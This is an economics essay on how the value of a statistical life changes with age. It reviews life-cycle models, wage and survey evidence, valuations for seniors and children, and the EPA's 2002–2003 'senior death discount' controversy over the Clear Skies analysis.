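# How the value of a statistical life varies with age, and what that means for valuing extinction risk

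## What a statistical life is, and why theory says its value changes with age

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the figure that economists and government agencies use to put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death. To judge whether a rule on air pollution or car safety is worth its cost, an agency multiplies the number of deaths it expects the rule to prevent by the VSL and compares the result with the cost. Prevented deaths often account for most of the benefit of environmental rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the benefits of the Clean Air Act from 1970 to 1990 at more than $22 trillion, about 80 percent of which came from lower mortality (Aldy and Viscusi, *Age Differences in the Value of Statistical Life*, 2007).

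Age matters because the VSL is often estimated from the choices of people much younger or older than those the rules protect. Many estimates come from the wages of workers in risky jobs, whose average age in the relevant studies is 35 to 40. The people who stood to benefit from the EPA's 1999 rule on sulfur in gasoline were over seventy on average. If a seventy-year-old would pay much less or much more than a forty-year-old for the same cut in risk, a single figure misstates the rule's value. The same doubt applies to using the VSL for catastrophes that could kill everyone, since those would affect people of every age.

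### The price of a small risk

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up for a benefit, in this case a lower chance of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay at most $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. The VSL for this group is therefore $10 million. The life is "statistical" because nobody can tell beforehand whose life would be saved.

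The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which a person would trade money for a very small reduction in the risk of death. Newbold (2011), in *Valuing Health Risk Changes Using a Life-Cycle Consumption Framework*, an EPA working paper, stresses that it is neither a person's intrinsic worth nor the sum anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. He suggests picturing a graph of payment against the size of the risk reduction. The curve starts at zero and rises but gradually flattens, and the VSL is its slope at zero. Someone who pays $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 risk of death has a VSL of about $10 million, but could hardly pay that much to escape certain death, if only because few people have it. Newbold thinks "price of risk" would be a better label. People trade money for risk whenever they buy a smoke alarm or take a dangerous job for the higher wage.

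A related figure, the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY), spreads the VSL over the years a person can expect to live. Aldy and Viscusi, in *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* (2008), calculate it as

VSLY = r·VSL / [1 − (1 + r)^−L]

where L is remaining life expectancy in years and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later years count for less. It is the same arithmetic that turns a lump sum into equal yearly payments. Take a forty-year-old with 40 years to go, a VSL of $10 million and a discount rate of 3 percent. The VSLY comes to about $433,000.

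Suppose an analyst values a year of life at $433,000 for everybody. A sixty-year-old with 23 years left then has a VSL of about $7.1 million, and somebody with one year left has a VSL of little more than $400,000. A constant VSLY forces the VSL to fall as remaining life expectancy shrinks, even though it sounds neutral. People's own willingness to pay may or may not fall in this way, since it depends on their money as well as their remaining years.

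### What a person gives up and what a person gets

The standard way to work this out is a life-cycle model, in which a person plans spending and saving over a lifespan of uncertain length. Most later work on age builds on the version in Shepard and Zeckhauser (1982), *Life-Cycle Consumption and Willingness to Pay for Increased Survival*. In that version, a person with no heirs to provide for gets utility, a numerical measure of satisfaction, from what he consumes in each period he is alive, and zero utility once he is dead. He chooses the spending plan that maximizes the sum of his utility over all future periods, with each period's utility multiplied by his chance of living to see it and later periods discounted.

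Offer this person a slightly lower chance of dying at the end of the current period. What he gains is the change in probability times v, the expected utility of everything that comes after. What he loses is the payment times u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption, meaning the extra satisfaction that one more dollar of spending would have brought him now. He should be willing to go on paying up to the point where gain and loss are equal, so per unit of risk

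willingness to pay = v(next period) / u′(c now).

The numerator of this ratio shrinks as he gets older because he has fewer years left. The denominator, u′, measures how much losing a dollar matters to him, and it falls as his spending rises. The more he has to spend, the more he will pay for the same stretch of future life. The value of his statistical life can therefore rise with age if his spending rises fast enough to outweigh the loss of remaining years.

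Shepard and Zeckhauser illustrate the ratio with a life of three periods, each thirty years long. The person starts with 100 units of wealth, earns nothing, receives no interest and does not discount the future. The utility of consuming c in a period is c^0.2, which rises with c but more and more slowly. The chance of death is 0.100 at the end of the first period and 0.333 at the end of the second, and death is certain by the end of the third. At the start, the person's chances of being alive in the three periods are therefore 1, 0.9 and 0.6.

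Suppose first that he has nobody to trade with. Money saved for old age is wasted if he dies first, so he spends more early on, with 41.6 units in the first period, 36.5 in the second and 22.0 in the third. His expected utility after the first period is 3.29. Dividing that by the marginal utility of consumption at 41.6 gives a willingness to pay of about 325 units of wealth per unit of risk, or 3.25 units for a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of death. One period later, his remaining expected utility is only 1.85, he is spending less, and his willingness to pay has dropped to about 165. (The table in the working paper gives 290 and 110, which do not follow from its formula.) Most of the drop comes from the shorter future. Lower spending also reduces his willingness to pay, but by less, and nothing offsets the decline because the example has no earnings.

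In the next case, he can buy a fair annuity, a contract that pays a fixed income for life and is priced at what the seller expects to pay out. At birth he can expect to live 2.5 periods, so his 100 units buy him 40 per period. With this utility function, each further period of life is worth five times its consumption to him, or 200 units. But if his chances of survival improve, the same wealth must cover more expected periods, which costs 40 units for each one added, so the net gain is 160 per expected period. At the end of the first period he has 1.667 expected periods ahead of him if he survives, which makes his willingness to pay about 267. At the end of the second he has one, which makes it 160. His willingness to pay still falls with age, but more gently than before.

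Shepard and Zeckhauser add a variant that resembles a state pension. If someone else guarantees the 40 units per period however long he lives, he ignores the cost of spreading the money over more years and will pay the gross amounts, 333 and 200. This is sensible for him, but if everybody does it, the pension fund runs short, and people as a group spend more on staying alive than they would choose to if they bore the cost. Willingness to pay in old age depends partly on who pays for the extra years, which is easy to overlook when a survey or a market produces a single number.

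### Robinson Crusoe and perfect markets

For the full model, Shepard and Zeckhauser replaced the three periods with an American male life table and the earnings profile of men covered by Social Security, which they cut off at age 65. They kept the utility function and set both the interest rate and the discount rate at 5 percent. Earnings peaked at about age 50, at about $18,000 a year in 1978. Under this utility function, a man in the model would cut his consumption by 5 percent for the rest of his life to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying now.

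In the "Robinson Crusoe" case, a person can save but can neither borrow nor buy an annuity. Willingness to pay is $500,000 at age 20, peaks at $1.25 million at 40 and falls to $630,000 at 60. This inverted U recurs in the later literature.

The value of the worker's statistical life rises between 20 and 40 because his budget grows, not because his future becomes more valuable. Expected utility over his remaining life hardly changes between 20 and 35, then declines almost linearly, on a path that would reach zero at about 95. At 20 he earns far less than he will later and would like to spend some of that later income now, but no one will lend it to him. He therefore consumes exactly what he earns, and any payment for safety reduces his already low consumption. He can't spend beyond his current income until about 35. As his wage rises, the marginal utility of a dollar falls, so the dollar value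 of his life rises even though its value in utility hardly changes. After 40 the dollar value falls because he has less life ahead of him and because he spends less, as he saves for an old age he may not reach.

With perfect markets the early squeeze disappears. The young man borrows against his future earnings, with insurance to clear the debt if he dies, and an annuity covers him against living too long. He consumes the same amount every year of his life. Under these conditions his willingness to pay splits into two parts:

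willingness to pay = expected future earnings + (yearly surplus × expected years left),

with earnings and years both discounted.

The earnings term counts the future wages he can spend if he survives. The surplus is the value to him of a year of life beyond what he consumes in it, and with this utility function it equals four times his consumption. For a twenty-year-old, in units of peak yearly earnings ($18,000), discounted future earnings are 11.7 and consumption is 0.652 a year. His discounted life expectancy is 17.94 years, so the surplus is 4 × 0.652 × 17.94, or 46.8. The total is 58.5 units, about $1.05 million. Only a fifth of this is earnings, which is why a method that values people by their lost wages gives a figure so far below what they would pay for their own survival. Such a method also values a retired person at nothing, whereas here the surplus remains after wages stop.

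The $1.05 million figure comes from the published version of the study, *Survival versus Consumption* (1984), where the value rises to $1.07 million at 25 and then falls to $600,000 at 60. The working paper had $1.26 million at 20 and $830,000 at 60. The working paper's figure for age 20 uses a yearly surplus of five times consumption, although its own definition gives four. The value rises slightly until 25 because the well-paid years are getting closer and so are discounted less. After that it falls, as the shrinking number of remaining years would by itself suggest.

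The two cases therefore differ mostly for the young. At 20 the man with perfect markets would pay about twice as much as Crusoe, but by 60 they would pay almost the same. Real people are somewhere in between, and Shepard and Zeckhauser looked at their savings to see where. The Crusoe model implies average wealth of 1.47 times average earnings, and two rough estimates for ordinary American households in 1972 were 1.49 and 1.97. Median net worth was only $760 in households whose head was under 35, against $13,200 for those with a head aged 55 to 64, a pattern that looks much like the Crusoe model. But this evidence is about how people save, and it gives little direct evidence of what they would pay to stay alive.

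The assumed curvature of the utility function is less well supported. Shepard and Zeckhauser chose an exponent of 0.2, but they acknowledge that 65 survey respondents, mostly students and faculty, appeared more averse to risk than it implies. A separate experiment with two people suggested curvature too strong for their function to represent. With more curvature, the marginal utility of money would depend more on how much a person has, so the budget would have a larger effect on the age pattern.

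### Why the direction stays open

The ratio alone does not guarantee that the VSL declines with age or follows a hump. Johansson (2002), in *On the Definition and Age-Dependency of the Value of a Statistical Life*, showed that the VSL could rise, fall or stay constant with age, depending on how consumption changes over a lifetime. This contradicts the common claim that there are strong theoretical reasons to expect a decline. In the three-period utility function, if a person's spending doubles, the dollars he will give for a fixed amount of future utility rise by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. His willingness to pay therefore rises unless his remaining utility has meanwhile fallen by more than about 43 percent.

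In *The Older the More Valuable*, Ng (1992) shows how far this can go. With a real interest rate of 4 or 5 percent, saving for a long time is worthwhile, and a person who does so becomes richer with age and cares less about each dollar. For one set of parameters that Ng considers plausible, the dollar value of life rises tenfold by age 60, even though its value in utility may fall throughout. Shepard and Zeckhauser had set the interest rate equal to the discount rate, which removes this reason to delay consumption. A good part of the disagreement over the theoretical age pattern comes from such assumptions about saving, and further reasoning about how many years an older person has left will not settle it.

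One approach is to make the model more realistic and see how the value of a statistical life then changes with age. In *Heterogeneity in the Value of Life*, Aldy and Smyth (2014) simulated 10,000 Americans who are identical at age 20. Each year they decide how much to work, consume and save. Their wages are subject to temporary and permanent shocks that they cannot insure against. They retire by 65 on something like Social Security, and they die at the rates in the 2002 US life tables. Aldy and Smyth then calculated, for each person at each age, how much wealth that person would value as much as a slightly better chance of surviving the year.

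In Aldy and Smyth's model, the average VSL starts at about $3 million at age 20, peaks at about $8 million in the mid-forties and then declines. They set the height of the peak by choosing a constant in the utility function to match Aldy and Viscusi's estimate from wages. They did not fit the shape of the curve, and changing the constant moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape much.

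The simulation also changes the explanation for the inverted U. In the Crusoe story, the young are poor because nobody will lend to them. But when Aldy and Smyth loosened the borrowing limit, the inverted U remained. Their simulated young people did not want to borrow much, because a run of bad wage shocks might leave them with a debt they could not comfortably repay. Income risk that people cannot insure against therefore shapes the curve more than the borrowing limit does. This makes the inverted U more robust than it looked in 1982, since better access to credit would not be enough to flatten it.

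But among the simulated people with the worst luck in wages, at the fifth percentile of the distribution, the VSL falls steadily from age 20 on, because their incomes never grow enough to offset the loss of years. The VSL also varies more among people of the same age than it does across ages. At 45, someone at the 95th percentile has a VSL about 12 times that of someone at the fifth, whereas the average rises less than threefold between 20 and its peak.

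Length of life on its own has surprisingly little effect on the VSL. Aldy and Smyth ran the model separately for black and white Americans, and the VSL of white people peaked at over $9 million, nearly twice the peak for black people. Giving the simulated black workers the survival rates of white workers closed less than a tenth of that gap, while giving them white workers' wages closed more than nine tenths. The extra years come at the end of life, more than half a century away for a twenty-year-old, so discounting removes most of their value.

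## What wages and surveys show about age

In the life-cycle model, the VSL can either rise or fall with age, so we need data to tell which it does. Most of the data are on wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safe jobs, and the difference shows how much extra money workers want for a higher chance of dying at work.

### From a wage to a VSL

A hedonic wage regression is a statistical estimate of that difference. It relates the logarithm of each worker's hourly wage to the yearly death rate in his kind of job, holding constant his schooling, occupation, region, union membership and other things that affect pay. These controls matter because the safest jobs are often the best paid, and a raw comparison would make danger look like something workers pay for. The version that Aldy and Viscusi used in their 2008 study also controls for nonfatal injuries and for the compensation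 a worker would get for one. The coefficient on the death rate is the proportional increase in pay for one more death a year per 100,000 workers, and

VSL = risk coefficient × hourly wage × 2,000 hours × 100,000.

For workers aged 35 to 44 in 2000, the coefficient was 0.0036, so one more death a year per 100,000 workers went with about 0.36 percent more pay. The results imply an after-tax wage of about $13.40 an hour for this group, so the extra pay was just under 5 cents an hour, or $97 over a working year of 2,000 hours. Together, 100,000 such workers would receive about $9.7 million in extra pay for the one additional death.

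Earlier researchers gave everyone in an industry or occupation the same death rate, whatever their age. This matters a good deal because older workers have fewer accidents but are much more likely to die from the ones they have. *Age Variations in Workers' Value of Statistical Life* (Aldy and Viscusi, 2003) reports that US manufacturing workers aged 20 to 24 had 3.5 injuries a year per 100 workers that caused them to miss at least a day of work, compared with 1.7 for those aged 55 to 64. The death rate rose over the same ages, from 2.65 to 4.62 per 100,000.

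Using an industry's average death rate can overstate the VSL of older workers if they face more risk than their younger colleagues. Suppose a dangerous industry pays its older workers $300 a year more than a nearly riskless one does, and that its annual death rate is 4 in 100,000 overall but 6 in 100,000 among older workers. The average rate gives a VSL of $7.5 million for the older workers, while their actual rate gives $5 million. Similarly, in real data, workers aged 55 to 62 appear to have a higher VSL than those aged 25 to 34 when industry averages are used. With death rates specific to each age group, Viscusi and Aldy (2007), in *Labor Market Estimates of the Senior Discount*, obtained $9.0 million at ages 35 to 44 and $3.7 million at 55 to 62.

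Even with better risk data, a low VSL late in a career may partly reflect the jobs on offer, as well as the pay workers want for taking risks. Employers can see a worker's age, and they may offer older people less extra pay for risky work because accidents at that age are more often fatal.

### The American profile from 18 to 62

For the 2008 study, Aldy and Viscusi used deaths recorded in the federal Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries to calculate a separate death rate for each of six age groups in each industry. They matched these rates to full-time workers aged 18 to 62 in the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey, for every year from 1993 to 2000. The table gives their VSL estimates in millions of 2000 dollars, with a simple average over the eight years.

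| Age group | VSL in 2000 | Lowest and highest year | Eight-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 3.74 | 0.95 to 6.45 | 4.21 |
| 25–34 | 9.43 | 6.72 to 9.95 | 7.89 |
| 35–44 | 9.66 | 5.68 to 9.66 | 8.19 |
| 45–54 | 8.07 | 1.79 to 8.70 | 5.18 |
| 55–62 | 3.43 | 2.77 to 4.30 | 3.54 |

The youngest and oldest workers had similarly low VSLs in 2000, but for different reasons. The youngest had a risk coefficient of 0.0028, almost the same as people aged 45 to 54, but an implied wage of only about $6.70 an hour. The oldest earned about $13.20 an hour, nearly as much as any age group, but their coefficient was only 0.0013. So on the left side of the inverted U, VSL rises with age largely because wages do, as the life-cycle model predicts. The decline on the right side depends on how accurately the regression measures older workers' extra pay for risk.

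That measurement is shaky because the data assign the same death rate to everyone of the same age group in the same industry. The 123,439 workers in the 2000 sample therefore provide much less information about risk than 123,439 independent observations would. When the standard errors are clustered to account for this, the oldest group's coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 95 percent range for its VSL runs from about −$1 million to nearly $8 million.

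Aldy and Viscusi report that the oldest group's VSL differs significantly from that of each of the three middle groups, but their test statistics match the smaller, unclustered standard errors. If we use the clustered standard errors and treat the groups' estimates as independent, only the difference from the 25-to-34 group is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The difference from the 35-to-44 group narrowly misses it.

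The estimates also vary widely from year to year. The VSL at 45 to 54 was $1.8 million in 1993 and $8.7 million in 1999, far too large a change to reflect that group's preferences. But the inverted U appears consistently. In all eight years, either the 25-to-34 or the 35-to-44 group had the highest VSL, and the oldest workers were well below both. The decline among the oldest workers looks real, though its size is uncertain.

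### Separating age from date of birth

Comparing thirty-year-olds with sixty-year-olds in the same year mixes the effect of age with the effect of birth year, which economists call a cohort effect. Someone born in 1940 could expect a lower lifetime income than someone born in 1970, and people with less money pay less for safety at any age.

To separate the effect of age from that of birth year, Aldy and Viscusi ran a regression for each single year of age in each of the eight years, 360 in all, and fitted a smooth curve to the resulting VSLs. The curve begins at $4.9 million at age 18, peaks at $8.3 million at 39 and falls to $1.7 million at 62. They then added an indicator for each year of birth. For people born in 1953, for example, the data run from age 40 in 1993 to age 47 in 2000, and the adjusted curve combines this age range with those of people born earlier and later. It begins lower,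 at $3.4 million, and peaks later, at $7.8 million at age 46. At 62 it is $5.1 million, three times the unadjusted figure. This suggests that much of the steep decline among older workers in the unadjusted curve comes from their having been born into a poorer generation.

A person's age and year of birth add up to the calendar year, so no regression can separate the effects of all three without an extra assumption. Aldy and Viscusi did not adjust for calendar year. If the estimates drifted upward during the 1990s for some unrelated reason, the drift would appear in their results as a combined effect of age and birth year. The VSL would then seem to increase with later birth and decline less in old age, which is what they found. The simple average of the five age groups did rise, from $4.8 million in 1993 to $6.9 million in 2000. Growing incomes may explain some of this, but the risk data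 also changed, because the regressions for later years average deaths over a longer period. The adjustment for birth year probably moves the curve in the right direction, but the exact peak age of 46 is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

In their 2007 review, Aldy and Viscusi recommend the unadjusted curve for a policy that lowers the risks of people alive today, because it describes what those people would pay now. The adjusted curve suits benefits that arrive decades later, when today's young adults will be old. Even so, *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi 2024) restates the adjusted curve in 2022 dollars to discuss current regulation. The restated values are $6.1 million at age 18, $14.3 million at 46 and $9.4 million at 62. The paper updates the 2008 figures for prices and incomes but adds no new wage data, so the doubts about the original curve still apply.

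### What happens to the value of a life-year

Dividing these VSLs over the remaining years of life gives a VSLY that also rises and then falls. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the VSLY adjusted for birth year peaks at $401,000 at age 54 and is still about $350,000 at 62, in 2000 dollars. An eighteen-year-old with a VSL of $3.4 million and some 60 years to live has a VSLY of about $120,000. Without the adjustment, the VSLY peaks at $375,000 at age 45 and drops to about $150,000 by the early sixties.

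Neither curve fits the life-year rule, which sets each person's VSL in proportion to remaining life expectancy. Americans can expect about 58 more years at age 20 and 39 at age 40, so under the rule a twenty-year-old's VSL is about one and a half times a forty-year-old's, and a newborn's is the highest of all. In the wage data, the youngest workers' VSL is less than half the peak. The conflict is clearest below age 40, where both curves rise while remaining life expectancy falls. Above 55, the conflict depends on the adjustment for birth year, since the unadjusted VSL falls even faster than it would under the rule.

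### Wage studies that disagree

Several older regressions made the decline with age look much steeper, even absurd. They allowed the pay premium for risk to change with age only along a straight line. In Thaler and Rosen's 1975 results, the VSL turns negative after age 42, which would mean older workers accept lower pay for more dangerous work. It turns negative at 48 in Viscusi's 1979 study, at 56 in a Canadian study and at 60 in a Swiss one.

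The straight line seems to be the cause. When Aldy and Viscusi fitted one to data from 1996, the VSL peaked at age 29 and became negative at 61. When they estimated each age group separately from the same data, workers aged 55 to 62 had a VSL of $2.9 million. More than 80 percent of the sample was between 25 and 54, so the slope of the line depended mostly on workers in that range, and that slope determined the values at both ends.

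In 2004, V. Kerry Smith and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. They estimated a VSL of about $14 million for workers aged 61 to 65, which they attributed to a greater dislike of risk. But they used industry-average death rates, which tend to inflate VSL estimates for older workers. Their regression also implied a VSL of about −$20 million for workers aged 50 and under, an error so large that the method is weak evidence about older workers.

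Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2004), in *Life-Cycle Consumption and the Age-Adjusted Value of Life*, found a much gentler decline. They studied 1,875 working men in 1997 and added household spending to the wage regression, because in theory spending drives the age pattern. In their most elaborate version, the VSL peaks at ages 47 to 51, at 2.36 times its level at 18 to 21. At 57 to 65 it is still 1.94 times that level, less than a fifth below the peak.

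This result does not necessarily contradict the drop in the 2000 wage data, because Kniesner and colleagues had no separate measure of how the premium for risk changes with age. When they let the premium vary with age, the difference was never statistically significant, so their age profiles use the same percentage premium for everyone. A man's estimated VSL therefore rises and falls with his predicted wage, which declines only a little before retirement. Applying the premium for ages 35 to 44 to the oldest workers in the 2008 study would give them a VSL of about $9.5 million instead of $3.4 million. The disagreement is about whether the percentage premium shrinks after 55, and a sample of 1,875 men is too small to show whether it does.

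### People over 65

None of these wage studies covers people in their seventies and eighties. Surveys can include them by asking what they would pay for a described reduction in risk. Krupnick and colleagues (2002) surveyed people aged 40 to 75 in Ontario and found that willingness to pay was roughly level until 70 and about a third lower after that, though the estimate for the oldest group was imprecise.

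Blomquist, Dickie and O'Conor (2011) covered a wider range of ages by asking about asthma treatments that lower the risk of death. Kniesner and Viscusi report that the VSL of adults in that survey, in 2022 dollars, stayed between $6 million and $10 million from age 23 to 75, peaking at $9.4 million at 66. It hardly declined until well into retirement, then fell steeply to $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92.

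Medical spending yields very different estimates. In *The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors*, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha (2024) assume that patients buy treatment until a little more is no longer worth its price to them. Suppose another $10,000 of care raises the chance of surviving the year by one in a thousand. Preventing one death then costs $10 million, of which patients pay $2.5 million if they cover a quarter of the bill. A patient who stops buying at this point has a VSL of $2.5 million.

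Sick people spend more on care and die sooner, which makes the effect of spending hard to measure. Among the 22,206 retired Americans in the sample, an extra $1,000 of spending was associated with a slightly higher death rate the next year, even after adjusting for recorded health. Ketcham and colleagues therefore looked for differences in spending unrelated to the patient's condition. Doctors treat more intensively in some regions than in others, and the researchers used records of 484,000 older people who had moved between regions to measure how much spending depended on place. From this regional variation alone, they estimated that $1,000 of care lowered the chance of dying in the following year by 0.189 percentage points (standard error 0.091).

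The resulting VSL, in 2024 dollars, is $930,000 at age 67, $324,000 at 77 and $123,000 at 87. It declines because extra care saves more lives among the very old, while the share of the bill that patients pay hardly changes, so if they still do not buy more care, their estimated value of survival is lower. At 67, people who call their health excellent have a VSL of nearly $2 million, about 20 times that of people in poor health. The upper confidence limit is about $5 million in the late sixties and under $2 million after 75, so statistical error alone cannot explain the gap between these estimates and the usual wage-based figures of $10 million or more.

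Something other than aging must account for most of that gap. The restated wage curve is at $9.4 million at 62, and five more years can hardly remove nine tenths of it. The medical estimates exclude anyone still working, which may explain part of the difference. But they also depend on patients knowing roughly how much an extra treatment improves their chances of survival, which the researchers needed a very large data set to work out. Ketcham and colleagues checked whether patients who made their own decisions, or who understood their insurance better, had different values, and the average changed by less than 10 percent. This is some reassurance that confusion over insurance didn't distort the estimates, but less that patients knew their survival odds. The estimates also base the price of treatment on the share of the year's bill that a patient paid, but 63 percent of the sample had supplementary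 insurance, which can make the next treatment cheaper than the average one.

Between ages 67 and 85, the VSL falls by roughly half in the asthma survey and by nearly nine tenths in the medical spending data. The levels differ even more, with the survey figure for people in their mid-eighties about 40 times the figure from the spending data.

### Children

Extending the wage curve below age 18 would bring the VSL close to zero for small children, but Kniesner and Viscusi see no empirical basis for doing so. Children have no income and do not choose their own risks, so researchers instead study what parents pay to protect them. This is a different quantity because it depends on the parents' budget and their feelings for the child. In the asthma survey, parents' answers implied a VSL of $19.9 million for a four-year-old but less than $9 million for a fifteen-year-old.

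Some other surveys also find that parents value a child's safety at about twice their own. In a US survey on pesticides in food, the VSL was $12 million to $15 million for children and $6 million to $10 million for adults. A French version gave €6 million for a child and €2 million for an adult. But in one analysis of the French answers, parents valued reducing a child's risk 2.6 times as much as reducing their own, and reducing another household adult's risk 2.5 times as much, so the premium there seems to apply to other family members of any age. In Italy and the Czech Republic, parents would pay 40 to 60 percent more to protect a child than an adult from a fatal road accident, but no more when the risk was cancer.

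Families' purchases do not show a consistent premium for children either. Car purchases imply about the same VSL for children and adults, while bicycle helmet purchases imply a lower one for children. For child car seats, one study estimated $1.4 million and another estimated $6.4 million to $11.5 million, which is within the same researchers' range for adult seat belts. This evidence is too inconsistent to justify a lower value for children, and Kniesner and Viscusi, who favor a single VSL for all ages in most regulation, conclude that it is also too inconsistent to justify a higher one.

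## The senior death discount and later age adjustments by regulators

In 2002, EPA tried a lower value for older people in its analysis of Clear Skies, a Bush administration bill to cut power plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury by about 70 percent. Most of the measured benefit came from fewer deaths from fine particles in the air, and most of those deaths are among older people. In the main estimate in its *Technical Addendum* (2002), EPA valued every avoided death at $6.1 million, regardless of age. In the alternative estimate, it started from $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for older people. Critics called this 37 percent cut the "senior death discount."

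The cut came from British survey results that the economist Michael Jones-Lee published in 1989, in which a seventy-year-old would pay 63 percent as much for safety as a forty-year-old. In results he published in 1993, the ratio was 92 percent. EPA chose the lower ratio to show the largest effect that age might have. It also applied both sets of results to its main estimate, which reduced the total benefits for 2020 by 41 percent using the 1989 results and by 8 percent using the 1993 results.

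Accounts differ on the age at which the discount began. Seelye and Tierney (2003), in *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies*, put it at 70, while Kniesner and Viscusi put it at 65. EPA's own text describes a single adjustment at 65 but then assigns the $2.3 million value to people over 70. The results tables divide the deaths at 65, so the discount took effect at that age. The figure of 70 probably comes from the survey ratio, which compares a 70-year-old with a 40-year-old.

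### From $93 billion to $11 billion

If a rule prevents 100 deaths, valued at $6.1 million each, the benefit is $610 million. If 76 of those deaths are among people over 65, the share that Kniesner and Viscusi give for the Clear Skies bill, a 37 percent discount for the older group lowers the benefit to about $438 million, a reduction of 28 percent. Critics of the discount pointed to a much larger drop of 88 percent in the bill's yearly health benefits projected for 2020, from $93 billion under the main estimate to $11 billion under the alternative.

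Most of the difference came from other assumptions. In the alternative estimate, EPA counted only deaths within days or weeks of a rise in pollution, not those from long exposure, so the number of deaths avoided in 2020 fell from 11,900 to 7,200. EPA took the starting value of $3.7 million from five surveys, whereas for the main estimate it averaged 26 studies, mostly of wages. It also assumed that people killed by pollution would otherwise have lived only five more years, or six months if they died of chronic lung disease, and it valued only that lost time.

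The table shows the value of the deaths avoided in 2020, in billions of 1999 dollars, as these changes are applied one after another. The first and last figures are EPA's, and those in between are calculated from its inputs.

| Assumption added | Value of deaths avoided |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 88.9 |
| Only deaths soon after exposure | 56 |
| Starting value from surveys alone | 34 |
| 37 percent less for people aged 65 and over | 24 |
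| Only five years or six months of life lost | 9.4 |

When the changes are applied in this order, the discount accounts for about $10 billion of a fall of almost $80 billion. If the discount is applied last, it accounts for less than $5 billion, because the other changes have already reduced the sum it applies to. EPA recalculated the alternative in May 2003 with newer methods, and total benefits for 2020 rose from $14 billion to $19 billion. Dropping the discount alone would add about as much. Even the lower total was more than twice the bill's estimated cost of $6.5 billion.

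The assumption about lost years also made an older person's death count for more than a younger person's, even though this calculation gave the senior death discount its name. EPA spread $3.7 million over 35 years for younger people and $2.3 million over 10 years for older ones, or roughly $172,000 and $273,000 a year. (The addendum prints slightly lower yearly values, but these are the ones that fit its results.) Five lost years then came to $0.79 million for a younger person and $1.25 million for an older one. Without the discount, the older person's death would have counted for about $2 million.

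John Graham, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, defended himself by citing the higher yearly value for older people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. This defense is weak because older people got the higher value only because EPA assumed that a forty-year-old killed by pollution would have died within five years anyway. EPA acknowledged that five years might be wrong for many of the deaths.

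### The protest and the retreat

In the spring of 2003, EPA officials toured the country to hear older people's concerns about pollution. In Los Angeles, some protesters wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off." On May 7, Christie Whitman, the head of EPA, announced in Baltimore that the agency had dropped the discount and would not use an age-adjusted analysis in its decisions. Graham told Seelye and Tierney that the calculation had been dropped because it relied on an old study, but he remained committed to counting years of life as well as lives. Senator Joe Lieberman noticed the difference and, in a letter of May 20 reproduced in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003), asked Graham to give up the discount and any other method with the same effect.

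By then the discount had few defenders. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003), Jones-Lee said he would not argue for his old figure, and a study by the research institute Resources for the Future had found no meaningful variation with age in the United States. On May 30, Graham advised agencies to stop using the factor and apply the same VSL to people of all ages. He also recommended showing results using both VSL and VSLY, with a larger VSLY for older people. In September the White House budget office included similar advice in Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on analyzing regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* notes that the circular does not specify how much larger the VSLY should be or at what age a person becomes a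 senior citizen.

The Center for Effective Government objected that a larger VSLY would not help, since older people would still have fewer years to multiply it by. This is true if analysts count the years each person actually has left and don't raise the yearly value enough to cancel the difference. But in its *Technical Addendum* (2003), EPA again assumed five lost years for nearly everyone. For older people, it spread the full $3.7 million over ten years, which gave $434,000 a year, so an older person's death now counted for about two and a half times as much as a younger person's. The alternative total for 2020 was still only $23 billion, against $113 billion in the main estimate.

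According to *Cheapening the Value Of Life*, a critique by the environmental group NRDC, a 35 percent version of the discount remained in a side calculation for a rule on diesel engines.

Other governments had made similar adjustments. In 2000, Canada used a VSL for people over 65 that was 25 percent lower than for younger people, according to Resources for the Future's *Valuing Reductions in Mortality Risk*. If three quarters of the deaths avoided are among older people, as with Clear Skies, that discount lowers the total benefit by about 19 percent. In 2001, the European Commission recommended a VSL that declines with age, and it later moved to valuing life-years. The value of a life-year in its air-quality analyses comes from a single 2004 study, according to Concawe, a research body of the European oil industry. The study's median was €52,000 and its mean was €118,000. At those values,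 ten lost years would be worth between €0.5 million and €1.2 million before discounting.

### Should an older person's death count for less?

The simplest argument for adjusting for age is that ten more years of life are a larger benefit than one. Graham said that counting only lives hides the difference between a rule that gives older people five or ten more years and a rule that gives them one. Kniesner and Viscusi accept this argument for very short extensions, such as a drug that gives dying patients a few more months, and would apply a VSLY estimated for the patients' own age group. They reject it as a general rule because willingness to pay in the wage data does not follow the number of years workers have left to live.

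Counting years would also change which regulations look worthwhile. In 1997, Viscusi and two colleagues calculated what regulations cost per life saved when each death is weighted by the years of life lost, relative to a death in a car crash. The cost more than doubled for environmental rules, and tripled for some of them, but barely changed for rules on workplaces, consumer products and transport. People who think years of life are what matter would consider the adjusted costs more accurate.

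Supporters of "fair innings" argue that it is fair to put the young first because older people have already had most of a normal lifespan. During the Covid pandemic, some people used this argument to favor younger patients when ventilators and hospital beds were scarce. Opponents reply that everyone has an equal claim to protection. Lieberman called the discount "immoral and discriminatory," and the NRDC considered such adjustments objectionable to anyone who believes in equal protection.

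The legal scholar Cass Sunstein answers the charge of discrimination by arguing that if regulators value life-years, the same people gain when they are young and lose when they are old, so the rule treats people alike over a lifetime. Ladik quotes this argument with approval in *The Benefits and Costs of Sound Economics*. But it only works for people who live under the rule from the start, because someone who is already 75 when regulators adopt it bears the loss without having had the gain.

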